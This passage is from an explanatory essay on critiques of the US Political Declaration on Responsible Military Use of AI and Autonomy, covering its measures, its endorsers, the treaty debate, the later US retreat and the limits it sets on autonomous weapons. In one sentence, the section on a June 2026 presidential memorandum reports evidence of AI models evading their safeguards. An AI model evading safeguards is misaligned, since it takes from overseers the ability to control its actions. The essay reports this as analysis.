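# Criticism of the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI, and the Replies to It

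## What does the Declaration ask of states, and who objected to it?

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* is a short, voluntary statement of how armed forces should develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). The United States proposed it in February 2023 and issued a revised version that November. By the end of 2024, 58 states had endorsed it. Endorsing it is a public declaration of support that creates no duty under international law. The Declaration covers every military use of AI, including payroll software, but the dispute over it has mostly concerned autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Campaigners want a treaty to restrict such weapons, and some of them saw the Declaration as an attempt to prevent one.

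### From Pentagon policy to diplomacy

The Netherlands and South Korea organised the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. On the second day Bonnie Jenkins, then the US Under Secretary of State for Arms Control, announced the Declaration and invited all states to join, according to Reuters' *US issues declaration on responsible use of AI in the military* (2023). Only the United States backed the Declaration at that point, while 57 governments, including China's, supported a separate and vaguer "call to action" issued when the summit closed that day.

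Little in the Declaration was new to American officials. An article in the American Journal of International Law, *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), traces the Declaration's approach to the Defense Department's 2018 AI strategy and to five ethical principles it adopted in 2020: responsibility, equity, traceability, reliability and governability. NATO had already adopted much the same list. The Declaration also drew on Directive 3000.09, the department's internal 2012 policy on autonomy in weapon systems, which the department updated on 25 January 2023, three weeks before the summit.

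Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who led that update, explained the directive in *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024), the transcript of an interview with him at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The directive does not ban any type of weapon, but it requires several of the department's most senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon system before development and again before fielding, with exceptions such as systems that protect a base from many missiles at once. Horowitz saw a "through line" from this kind of internal rule to the Declaration, which carries the same ideas into foreign policy.

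It is less clear how much of the Declaration Horowitz wrote, though he probably didn't write it alone. *Rules of Engagement*, a profile by his home university, the University of Pennsylvania, credits him with writing it, but Horowitz himself called it a collaboration across the US government. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, also took part. His commentary with an army legal adviser, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks 2023), attributes the Declaration to a number of people in the Defense and State Departments, along with allies and partners.

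### The ten measures

States have endorsed the version of November 2023 (the November text), not the original of February 2023 (the February text). The November text begins with general statements. Military AI must comply with international law, and in particular with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict and obliges forces to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid disproportionate harm. Its use must also fall within a responsible human chain of command. Ten measures follow, lettered A to J. In plain words, states should see to it that:

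- A. their armed forces adopt these principles and put them into practice;
- B. they take steps, such as legal reviews, to keep their use of military AI within international law, and consider how AI could improve the protection of civilians;
- C. senior officials oversee the development and deployment of AI with high-consequence applications, weapons included;
- D. they work to minimise unintended bias;
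- E. the relevant personnel take appropriate care in developing, deploying and using AI;
- F. their own defence staff can understand and audit the methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation behind a system;
- G. people who use a system, or approve its use, have enough training to know its limits and to resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily;
- H. each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and its engineers design it for them;
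- I. systems undergo rigorous testing for safety, security and effectiveness throughout their lives, with checks on those that keep learning to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded;
- J. there are safeguards against failure, such as the ability to switch off a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways.

Endorsing states also commit to implementing the measures, announcing their support publicly, releasing "appropriate information" about implementation, and continuing to talk to one another. They will promote the measures to other states, but "without prejudice to ongoing discussions on related subjects in other fora". This qualification matters because states were already discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations.

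The Declaration defines its terms broadly. AI means the ability of machines to perform tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence, and autonomy is a spectrum that involves a system operating without further human intervention after activation. Steene and Jenks stress that "military AI capabilities" includes not only weapons but also intelligence analysis, accounting, recruitment, and tools that help commanders decide. They explain that measure D concerns only *unintended* bias because an army might deliberately build a preference into promotion software, such as one for officers with language skills. Wording that has to cover both promotion software and missiles will tend to be general, and much of the later argument is about how general it is.

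The February text had twelve points, all of which appear in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*. Ten of them were reworded and became the ten measures. The drafters moved another, on continuing discussions among states, to the list of commitments, and dropped the one on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. They also added material, and Kahn (2024), in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*, points to the language on automation bias and the suggestion that states use AI to protect civilians better. According to Palayer and Bruun (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the drafters rewrote the text because the first version had won little support and Washington wanted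 more.

### Who endorsed it, and when

For more than eight months, no other government publicly joined. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* reported no announced endorsers as of 30 October 2023. Two days later, Vice President Kamala Harris, in Britain for a summit on AI safety, named the first group. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) lists 31 nations that had joined the United States, for a total of 32. Within two weeks, the State Department had endorsements from 45 foreign governments, which brought the total to 46, according to Fox Business' *US initiative for 'responsible' military use of AI picks up support*.

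Some sources for the later totals do not make clear whether they include the United States. Horowitz put the total at 51, "including the United States", on 9 January 2024. Kahn gave 49 the same month, which was probably out of date. Breaking Defense's *40-plus countries convening next week to thrash out ‘responsible AI’* (2024) gave 53 in mid-March. Its reporter compared that total with November's 46, "US included", so it almost certainly includes the United States too. One more state joined during the first meeting of endorsing states, on 19 and 20 March, bringing the total to 54, as the meeting's university co-host reported in CISSM's *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI* (2024). The University of Pennsylvania profile gives 58 for 27 November 2024, and Palayer and Bruun give the same number for the end of that year. Neither specifies whether this includes the United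 States, but if the counting stayed consistent, 57 other states had joined by then.

The Declaration's endorsers extend beyond the usual American allies. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), by Michael Depp of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes that more than half are European. But Singapore, Malawi, Libya and the Dominican Republic also joined. So did Ukraine, which has used AI-guided drones in war. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea did not endorse it, and Breaking Defense also noted the absence of India and of most Arab and Muslim-majority states.

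### The talks in Geneva

Many of the objections make sense only in light of an older negotiation over autonomous weapons. It takes place among members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN-backed treaty of 1981 that bans or restricts weapons that states consider excessively injurious or indiscriminate. The talks began informally in 2014 and since 2017 have been held in a group of governmental experts that meets in Geneva. The group decides by consensus, so in practice every participating state has a veto.

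The experts agreed on a set of guiding principles, which the treaty's members endorsed in 2019, but by the end of 2024 the experts had still not agreed on what an autonomous weapon is. Most states supported the usual description, a weapon that selects and engages targets without further human intervention once activated. Palayer and Bruun report that Russia and Türkiye wanted an agreed definition before any discussion of regulation. The group's mandate to 2026 was to formulate elements of "an instrument, without prejudging its nature". That wording leaves open whether the result should be binding, which states disagree about.

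A clear majority of states want a treaty or protocol that would legally bind the states that join it. A common two-tier proposal would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. Campaigners also want the law to require meaningful human control, which means that a person understands and can govern each use of force.

The United States and several other military powers prefer voluntary guidance. They think humanitarian law already applies to these weapons and that states need help applying it. In May 2023 the United States and six partners, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, proposed draft articles based on existing law. The group did not adopt these articles or the proposals of other states.

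Some states have supported both a binding ban and the Declaration. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) names Austria, New Zealand and Spain among the states that had proposed negotiations on a ban, and all three later endorsed the Declaration.

### The critics and the defenders

The most vocal critic is Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that has campaigned for a treaty since 2013. Its *Ethical Considerations Statement to UNGA informal consultations on LAWS* (2025) says it represents more than 270 organisations in over 70 countries. Its response to the Declaration, *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023), contains most of the objections that others have since repeated, namely that the Declaration has no legal force, prohibits nothing, sets no specific limits, and resists the growing momentum for a treaty.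 The coalition was still calling for laws instead of guidelines at the third REAIM summit, in A Coruña in February 2026 (Stop Killer Robots, 2026).

Human Rights Watch co-founded the coalition, so its criticism is not independent of the coalition's. Its advocacy director, Mary Wareham, told the Geneva experts in its *Statement to Convention on Conventional Weapons GGE Meeting* (2023) that the American and Dutch documents of February could encourage even greater investment in autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association, a nongovernmental group in Washington, was milder, calling the Declaration a "positive signal" and its principles commendable, but it objected that a state could endorse the principles and break them with impunity.

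Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force major general and military lawyer, objected from the opposite direction. He argued that the United States should not accept restrictions that international law does not require, since they might hamper its commanders. Depp (2023) answers both Dunlap and Stop Killer Robots in *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral*.

The Declaration's defenders include the officials who produced and promoted it, among them Jenkins at the State Department and Horowitz and Steene at the Pentagon. Their accounts are good evidence of what the drafters intended but weaker evidence of whether the Declaration worked. The fullest defence from outside government is by Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who published it in Lawfare, an online journal of national security law. She treats the Declaration as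 a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step, such as sharing information, that lowers the risk of misunderstanding or accident between states.

Depp, at CNAS, made a similar case, but warned in April 2023 that without real diplomatic effort the Declaration "could easily die on the vine". In November 2025, after American work on it had halted, his CNAS colleagues Jacob Stokes, Paul Scharre and Josh Wallin urged the Trump administration to build on it (*To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards*, Breaking Defense).

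Critics and defenders of the Declaration have sometimes been discussing different versions of it. The Arms Control Association published its assessment on 16 February 2023, the day the Declaration was announced. Wareham tweeted her criticism the same day, as did Ousman Noor of Stop Killer Robots, who called the Declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years"; Gizmodo reproduced both tweets. The coalition's longer statement appeared within about a week, and Wareham spoke in Geneva on 6 March. All of them were responding to the February text, before any other state had endorsed it. Kahn, Steene and Jenks were defending the November text, which dozens of governments had endorsed. The revised Declaration is still voluntary, so the complaint about its lack of legal force still applies. Objections to particular provisions or omissions need to be checked against the November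 text, which is stronger than the February one in some places and weaker in others.

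## Does it matter that the Declaration is not legally binding?

Both sides agree that the Declaration is voluntary, but they disagree about whether a text of this kind can change what armed forces do. In 2023 they could only predict its effects. The government that proposed the Declaration has since stopped working on it, which provides limited evidence on the question.

### The argument about impunity

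The Arms Control Association made its case in a press release quoting three of its experts. Shannon Bugos, a policy analyst, first noted that the United States had resisted negotiating binding rules at the Geneva talks. Yet in October 2022 it had joined an Austrian-led statement of concern about autonomy in weapons. On this account, the United States acknowledged a problem and then offered nonbinding principles, although others had asked for binding rules.

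Michael Klare, a senior fellow at the Arms Control Association, argued that nobody can readily enforce the Declaration's principles because they are not formal rules or regulations. He said that any state, including the United States, could therefore endorse the Declaration, claim to be abiding by its principles, and then "violate them with impunity". Klare concluded that principles would not adequately protect people from autonomous weapons, and Daryl Kimball, the association's director, called on governments to begin negotiations in Geneva.

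Klare's argument holds only for the measures that go further than existing law clearly requires, such as review by senior officials, training against automation bias, and testing throughout a system's life. No court could require a state to take these measures on the basis of the Declaration. The argument doesn't hold for conduct that humanitarian law already prohibits. A commander who uses AI to attack civilians breaks that law whether or not his government has endorsed the Declaration, and whatever enforcement that law has still applies.

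States can also violate a commitment with impunity if no one notices. This can happen even under a binding treaty if it has no inspections, and military software is probably harder to inspect than missiles or warships. Some of what Klare objected to is therefore a verification problem, which making the Declaration legally binding would not solve on its own.

### Confidence-building and self-interest

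Kahn defends the Declaration by a different standard. She worries mainly about accidents. AI is often brittle, meaning that a system can work flawlessly in tests and then fail in the field. An adversary might mistake such a failure for a deliberate attack. Even without a court to enforce it, a confidence-building measure can help by encouraging states to make their systems reliable and to be clear about their intentions.

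Kahn draws her precedents from the Cold War. They include the hotline between Washington and Moscow, the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the American and Soviet navies, and the advance notice of major troop movements that states promised in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. Each addressed one narrow way that states might misread each other, and she thinks they worked because they reinforced one another. She calls the Declaration a necessary starting point that "cannot be the only step", and wants states to find a way to measure progress on its principles.

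The comparison is helpful, but it gives the Declaration only limited support. The Incidents at Sea Agreement was legally binding and the Helsinki Final Act was not, so the precedents do not settle whether a binding agreement is necessary. They were also agreements between rivals, and most involved acts that the other side could observe, such as giving notice of a troop exercise. Most of the Declaration's measures concern training, design and testing inside a defence ministry, where a rival cannot see whether anything has changed.

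Horowitz appealed more to countries' self-interest. He told CSIS that the Declaration's norms were a form of good governance, and that safe military AI was "in everybody's interest" because no country wants systems that behave unpredictably or raise the risk of miscalculation. He had just made the same point about Directive 3000.09, saying that an unsafe or unpredictable weapon "doesn't work". If he is right, enforcement matters less, because an army that skips testing mainly harms itself.

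This argument is persuasive for weapons that might hit the army's own troops. It is weaker where the harm falls on other people, such as civilians whom a system mistakes for fighters, and where competition rewards speed. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem of competition in February 2026 as a "prisoner's dilemma". He said governments want responsible restrictions but do not want to limit themselves compared with their adversaries.

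American officials argued that the Declaration helps even armies that already have good reasons to comply, because many of them lack the expertise. On this view, it is closer to a training programme than to an arms control agreement. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) reports that Madeline Mortelmans, then a senior Pentagon official, said the aim was to build states' ability to meet the standards and that the Declaration was "not just a piece of paper". A State Department official told Breaking Defense that poorer countries could "get ahead of the issue" before they invested in military AI.

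The analysts at CNAS mostly wanted more countries to join the Declaration. In April 2023 Depp urged Washington to work with its closest allies to turn a unilateral statement into a shared commitment, and he considered the broad wording a strength because many countries could easily agree to it. Writing for CNAS a year later, he acknowledged that the Declaration was neither a binding treaty nor a detailed framework, but called it a blueprint for a growing consensus. He still wanted to add the most important American military allies that had not endorsed it. Broad wording makes a text easier to join, but it also makes a breach harder to identify, which was part of Klare's complaint.

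### The absence of China and Russia

Gregory Allen, who interviewed Horowitz at CSIS, asked what it meant that neither Russia nor China had endorsed the Declaration. Horowitz said that he hoped all countries would join, that the trend was in the right direction, and that the United States and China had agreed in November 2023 to resume talks between their armed forces. He did not explain why Russia and China had not endorsed the Declaration. Neither had joined by the time American work on it stopped.

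The two governments' reasons are only partly known. When the United States presented its framework in The Hague, China recommended working through the United Nations, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence* (2023). At the 2024 REAIM summit in Seoul, China declined to endorse the outcome document mainly because of a passage on human involvement in nuclear decisions, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* (2026). That objection cannot fully explain why China has not joined the Declaration, because its November 2023 text had dropped the nuclear provision.

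Russia opposed even a UN resolution on military AI in 2024. Palayer and Bruun list several of its reasons, including unclear terms, the risk of fragmenting existing talks, and the complaint that the resolution reflected the views of a non-inclusive group of states. Russia would presumably have made the last complaint more strongly about a text drafted in Washington.

The absence of China and Russia weakens Kahn's argument most. She fears accidents between rivals, and an arrangement among the United States and its partners can reduce these only by making one side's systems more reliable. The absence matters less if the aim is to help willing militaries improve. It is also a problem for the treaty that critics prefer, which would not bind China or Russia unless they joined it.

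### What the text offers in place of enforcement

The ten measures describe what states "should" do. The commitments that follow use the firmer "will", as the copy in AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) shows. They include releasing information, continuing discussions, and refining or adding to the measures as endorsing states find appropriate. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, summarises these provisions with the words "requires" and "mandates", which are too strong for a text without legal force.

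The promise to release information is the closest the Declaration comes to a check on compliance, and it is weak. The text sets no deadline or reporting format, names no body to receive or compare reports, and lets each state decide what is appropriate to release. Measure F covers auditing, but Steene and Jenks explain that the drafters did not mean it to require access for outsiders. That is understandable, since few governments would open their military software to outsiders, but it leaves other states and the public dependent on what each government chooses to publish about itself.

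Regular meetings could have partly compensated for the Declaration's lack of legal force. Officials are more likely to make progress if they have to report on it to colleagues every year, and weaker administrations can copy what works elsewhere. The United States organised the first such meeting within five months of the revised text.

### The plenary of March 2024

Delegates from 46 endorsing governments, including the United States, and observers from 14 others attended the meeting at the University of Maryland, according to Breaking Defense. The sessions were closed to the public. According to CISSM, states including South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands explained how they were turning the principles into policy. Unintended bias came up repeatedly, partly because a biased system might misidentify civilians as targets.

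Much of the agenda came from the Pentagon, whose officials presented the Responsible AI Toolkit, a public online guide for people who build or buy military AI. A few days later, the toolkit's chief architect, Matthew Kuan Johnson, said the next task was to develop benchmarks, tests and metrics "so you can actually demonstrate how you are following the principles". Critics of the Declaration could have agreed that these were missing.

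The participants set up three working groups, which between them covered every measure except the general one, A:

- **Assurance**, under the United States and Bahrain, took the technical measures on well-defined uses, testing and safeguards (H, I and J).
- **Accountability**, under Canada and Portugal, took those on appropriate care, auditable documentation and training (E, F and G).
- **Oversight**, under Austria, took those on legal review, senior officials and bias (B, C and D).

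The groups were to work for a year and report to a second plenary in 2025, at a place still to be chosen. The State Department official told Breaking Defense that the United States wanted annual meetings to continue indefinitely, hosted by other endorsing states, with smaller workshops and wargames in between.

Published results are hard to find. Palayer and Bruun, who reviewed the year's diplomacy, describe the plenary and the groups' plans to exchange technical knowledge and develop standards, but they cite no implementation report from a state or a working group. The briefings in Maryland may have covered a good deal, and some endorsing states have published their own military AI policies. Still, there seems to be no public record that an outsider could use to compare what endorsing states did before and after they joined.

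### The American reversal

The process "stopped", according to Just Security, when Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025. The promised second plenary does not appear to have taken place.

American policy at the United Nations changed later that year. In its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), dated 27 October, the United States rejected global governance of AI while claiming to set "the global gold standard for responsible military use of AI". On 6 November the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted on a resolution about military AI that mainly called for three days of informal discussion. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reported that it passed by 166 votes to five, with five abstentions. The United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024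 but voted against this one, alongside Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi. It opposed the text again when the full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 167 votes to five, as Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) record in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

In its *Explanation of vote*, the United States argued that the resolution risked leading to centralised control over a critical technology and over American "warfighters". It also boasted that the Pentagon had been the first military to issue a policy on autonomy in weapons and to adopt ethical principles for AI. The Declaration grew out of those documents. The United States also welcomed engagement with other countries "outside the UN", which fairly describes the Declaration process, but it did not mention the Declaration.

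In January 2026 the Defense Department, by then calling itself the Department of War, issued a new AI strategy. Just Security found that it mentioned responsible AI only in a subtitle. The strategy called for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism" and limited military AI to "any lawful use". That limit keeps the United States' existing legal obligations but omits the voluntary practices that the Declaration had added, roughly as a critic of voluntary norms would have expected.

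The third REAIM summit met in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Waldersee reported that only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the outcome document, *Pathways to Action*, at the summit. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45, compared with more than 60 for the Seoul document in 2024. The United States, China and Russia are not among the 45, and RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) notes that *Pathways to Action* was the first REAIM outcome endorsed by neither the United States nor China.

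Some states hesitated over the summit document, even though it was not binding either. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Waldersee that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, and other attendees blamed uncertainty about relations between Washington and Europe. If governments thought voluntary texts had no consequences, they would have had little reason to hesitate, and the United States would not have bothered to vote against three days of discussion. This is modest evidence that states see a political disadvantage in such commitments even when they are not legally binding.

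The Pentagon did not abandon every practice in the Declaration. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes a presidential memorandum of 6 June 2026 that requires testing, evaluation, validation and verification of AI across the national security agencies, which is close to measure I. But the reason given was to protect American forces, and Klare attributes the administration's new caution to evidence of AI models evading their safeguards and to disputes with AI companies. The memorandum supports Horowitz's claim that armies have their own reasons to want reliable systems, but it is not evidence that the Declaration influenced anyone.

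### Leaving a declaration and leaving a treaty

The United States does not appear to have formally withdrawn its endorsement. Just Security and *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student project for the UN's disarmament research institute, both describe the change in American policy, but neither mentions a withdrawal. The November text contains no procedure for leaving. A government that loses interest can stop attending meetings or, in the case of the United States, stop organising them, without explaining why.

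Defenders of voluntary norms can fairly reply that states leave treaties too. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, and five European states gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. An administration that regards international rules on AI as a threat to sovereignty might well have left a treaty on autonomous weapons. More likely, the United States would never have joined one, since it opposed negotiating such a treaty even under Joe Biden, and ratification requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The realistic alternative to a voluntary declaration for the United States in 2023 was no commitment.

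Leaving a treaty is still slower and more public than leaving the Declaration. A state that withdraws from the CCW, for example, must give a year's notice, and if it is at war when the year ends, it stays bound until the war is over. The notice period gives other governments, legislators and campaigners time to object. The remaining members also remain legally bound and usually continue to meet.

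The Declaration's dependence on a single government, the United States, probably explains its halt at least as well as its lack of legal force does. The United States wrote the text, recruited the members and organised the only plenary. Canada, Portugal, Bahrain and Austria were free to continue their working groups without it, but there is no sign that they did. REAIM is also voluntary, but it depended much less on one sponsor. A different government hosted each summit, and the third went ahead, with weaker support, after the United States had stepped back.

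Klare's prediction has therefore partly come true. The United States let its promises of continued discussion and outreach lapse without any visible penalty, while still claiming to lead the world in responsible use. Too little information about implementation is public to tell whether it or any other endorsing state has also broken the measures on weapons and software. For the same reason, defenders cannot show that the Declaration improved anyone's practice. Kahn wrote in 2024 that the most crucial tasks were to sustain momentum and find a way to measure progress, and by that standard the effort has fallen short. But the process ran for little more than a year after the revised text, which is too short to show that voluntary norms cannot work.

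### Could middle powers take over?

Shortly after the A Coruña summit, Horowitz, who has since left the Pentagon, returned to the subject with Kahn in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* (2026). They argue that middle powers should lead without waiting for Washington or Beijing. Countries such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain created REAIM or hosted its summits, and Horowitz and Kahn suggest that REAIM could absorb some of the capacity-building work previously done under the Declaration. They would always invite the United States and China but not worry about how far either took part. They admit that this could make a broad international consensus less likely.

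The plan fits the Declaration's role in providing practical help better than its role in reducing accidents between great powers. A Dutch or Korean expert can teach another army to test its software without American involvement. But Mallory Stewart, the State Department official who opened the Maryland plenary, told Breaking Defense that the value of the Declaration process lay in governments discussing their difficulties with one another. Companies, academics and activists also attend REAIM, and some governments may be less frank in front of the activists.

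The membership partly overlaps. Austria, Canada and Portugal, which had led working groups under the Declaration, are on the list from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, though Bahrain is not. Money and staff are a bigger obstacle. An expert commission set up through REAIM had recommended a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts to share knowledge, which together would have done much of what the working groups were meant to do. RSIS reports that the A Coruña document included neither, and suggests that states are wary of the resources new bodies need. When the summit closed, no country had announced that it would host a fourth summit.

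## Does the Declaration set any limits on autonomous weapons?

A state could carry out every measure in the Declaration and still field a weapon that picks out people and kills them without further human action. This was a deliberate choice. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* describes the "responsible AI" approach behind the text as an attempt to facilitate military AI within guardrails, not to prohibit it. Nobody seriously argues that the Declaration bans any autonomous weapons, but people disagree about how much its measures constrain them in other ways and whether it should have banned some.

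### What Stop Killer Robots found missing

In February 2023 Stop Killer Robots criticized the Declaration for not prohibiting systems that target people or systems that cannot be used with meaningful human control. The group also objected that the Declaration did not limit how long a weapon may operate, over what area, or with how much force, and that it did too little to ensure that systems are predictable, understandable, explainable, reliable and traceable.

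The first two complaints are fully true of the November text. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* never uses the term "autonomous weapon", and it mentions weapons only in measures C and E, as examples of military AI. It contains neither "meaningful human control" nor the weaker American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The February text included the American phrase in its point on appropriate care, but the drafters removed it. The November text does refer to a "responsible human chain of command and control" and to training that enables people to make "context-informed judgments". A commander could satisfy both by deciding to launch a weapon that then chooses its own targets. The text also does not distinguish weapons that attack people from weapons that attack missiles or vehicles.

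The third complaint also holds, with a small reservation. Measure H requires "explicit, well-defined uses", and a careful state might include a time limit and a geographic boundary when defining a use. But a state could define the use as attacking enemy infantry anywhere along the front, and that would arguably be explicit too.

The fourth complaint is weaker. Measure I deals with reliability through testing, G with users' understanding of a system, F with traceability through auditable data sources and documentation, and J with unintended behaviour. Explainability is the main gap. The records required by F can show an auditor how engineers built a system, but may not show why it selected a particular target. Most of these provisions were already in the February text, so the coalition overstated this complaint from the start. A fairer objection would have been that the Declaration sets no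 minimum standard for any of these qualities.

### "Appropriate", "minimize" and "oversee"

In the official commentary, Steene and Jenks explain that testing must be "appropriate" as well as rigorous because some failures have worse consequences than others, and that the safeguards in measure J vary for the same reason. States should "minimize" unintended bias because nobody can eliminate it. These are sensible choices for a text that covers both payroll software and missiles. But each state judges for itself what is appropriate, so two states could test the same weapon to very different standards and both claim to comply.

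"Appropriate care" in measure E is even looser. To illustrate it, Steene and Jenks cite a Pentagon strategy that combines early attention to risk with developing AI "at the pace the Department needs". On that reading, urgency can affect how much care is appropriate.

Measure C calls on senior officials to oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence AI, but not its use. Steene and Jenks acknowledge this and refer readers to measures B, E and G for use. The division is understandable, since a minister cannot approve every launch, but it matters for autonomous weapons because their danger depends so much on where soldiers use them. A system that works well against ships in open water might be dangerous in a harbour, and nothing in the Declaration requires senior officials to restrict where it may be used when they approve it.

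The drafters loosened some provisions between February and November 2023, as a comparison with the earlier text shows:

- States should now take "appropriate" steps to keep their use of AI lawful, where the February text had "effective" steps.
- The ability to disengage or deactivate a system was something engineers should build in. It is now an example of a suitable safeguard.
- The February text suggested that states discuss how to apply the practices to their exports of military AI. The November text does not mention exports.

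The drafters tightened other measures by adding the language on automation bias and by requiring, in measure F, that development methods be transparent to defence staff as well as auditable.

### An illustration: a loitering munition that targets people

A loitering munition is a drone that carries a warhead and circles an area until it finds a target. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists Israel's Harpy and Russia's Lancet among weapons that use AI for critical functions. The case below is hypothetical.

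Suppose an endorsing state wants a munition that recognises armed people by camera, searches a few square kilometres for half an hour, and attacks without consulting its operator. The measures would apply roughly as follows:

- **Legal steps (B).** Lawyers consider whether the army could use it lawfully. A camera may detect a rifle but miss that the person holding it is surrendering, or is a farmer guarding livestock. If the lawyers conclude that no lawful use is possible, existing law rules the weapon out. If they can identify one, such as a stretch of front line that all civilians have left, the project continues.
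- **Senior oversight (C).** Senior officials examine the munition during development and before the army deploys it. They do not have to approve individual launches.
- **Bias, care and auditing (D, E, F).** Developers check whether the software mistakes some groups of people for fighters more often than others. Defence staff can inspect the images used to train it.
- **Training (G).** Operators and commanders learn how often it errs and in what conditions. They have to apply this knowledge before launch, because nobody reviews the individual targets.
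- **Defined use and testing (H, I).** The state specifies what the munition is for and tests it for that purpose. The Declaration sets no maximum rate of mistaken attacks.
- **Safeguards (J).** The state might add a recall signal. But as Gregory Allen noted in his CSIS interview with Horowitz, an army wants autonomy partly because jamming can cut the link to a remotely piloted weapon, and jamming would block a recall signal too. A timer that disarms the munition would probably be enough to satisfy the measure.

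A conscientious state might abandon the project at several of these points, or confine the munition to empty ground, so the measures have some value. But none of them forbids the weapon, and a state that followed them all could still deploy it. The ban on anti-personnel systems that the campaigners want would prohibit the state from building it, however well it performed in tests.

### Senior review in the Pentagon's own policy

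Directive 3000.09 has the same basic design. Horowitz told CSIS that it "does not prohibit the development of any systems". He said the 2023 revision was mostly meant to clear up confusion, because some outsiders suspected the Pentagon of "building killer robots in the basement" while some insiders believed the directive banned autonomous weapons. The two rounds of senior approval involve several undersecretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Horowitz called this process a "huge bureaucratic lift", and it may well deter weak proposals.

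Steene and Jenks cite this review as an example of what measure C means. But the directive is much more specific. It identifies which officials must decide and at what stages, while the Declaration leaves both to each state.

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published a critique of the directive in February 2023. They objected that senior officials can waive the review it requires "in cases of urgent military need". They also cited a Pentagon spokesperson's 2019 statement that no weapon had yet been required to go through that review. When they asked in January 2023 whether any had done so since, an official declined to discuss individual weapons. They found no definition of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and no indication of who decides what is appropriate. The revision had also deleted several references to "control", a word American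 diplomats had repeatedly objected to. The same official said the word had raised questions about its meaning and how it differed from "judgment".

The review did credit the Pentagon with now requiring designers to ensure that an autonomous weapon completes its attacks within a geographic area that matches its commanders' intentions, as well as within a set time. Stop Killer Robots wanted limits of roughly this kind in the Declaration. The United States proposed the Declaration without them, three weeks after putting them in its own policy.

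Only some of this criticism applies to the Declaration. The objections to the lack of prohibitions and to the vagueness of "appropriate" still apply. The objection to the waiver does not, because the Declaration has none, although a waiver would add little when each state already decides what oversight is appropriate. The objection to the undefined phrase about human judgment applied to the February text, but the drafters deleted the phrase from the November text.

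Human Rights Watch's comments on the Declaration itself are much shorter. In a tweet that Gizmodo reproduced, Mary Wareham dismissed "flawed political declarations" that would lead to automated killing. In a June 2026 briefing that discusses the Declaration together with the REAIM documents, Human Rights Watch criticises their "high-level and abstract language" and argues that talk of "responsibility" can obscure both the legal duties states already have and where they need new rules.

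Sources have since disagreed about whether the American requirement for human judgment still applies. In March 2026, Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* reported that the Pentagon's January memo on AI had "apparently removed" the requirement. But the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, published that summer, still treats it as part of the directive, so the memo probably did not formally repeal it.

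The same article describes draft legislation that would write both the requirement and the review process into law. Systems would have to let operators supervise and stop them, and keep records of the data and logic behind each target they select. The Senate Armed Services Committee, which endorsed the draft in June 2026, also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. A text can evidently be far more specific than the Declaration without banning autonomous weapons.

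### The replies from scope and existing law

Defenders of the Declaration mainly reply that critics have mistakenly judged it as a weapons agreement. Kahn argues that autonomous weapons are only a fraction of military AI, and that other governance efforts had mostly excluded the military. In her view, the Declaration fills this gap because it has "no carve-outs or exclusions". Horowitz told CSIS that many military uses of AI are in the back office, such as software that gathers files for the US Army's promotion boards.

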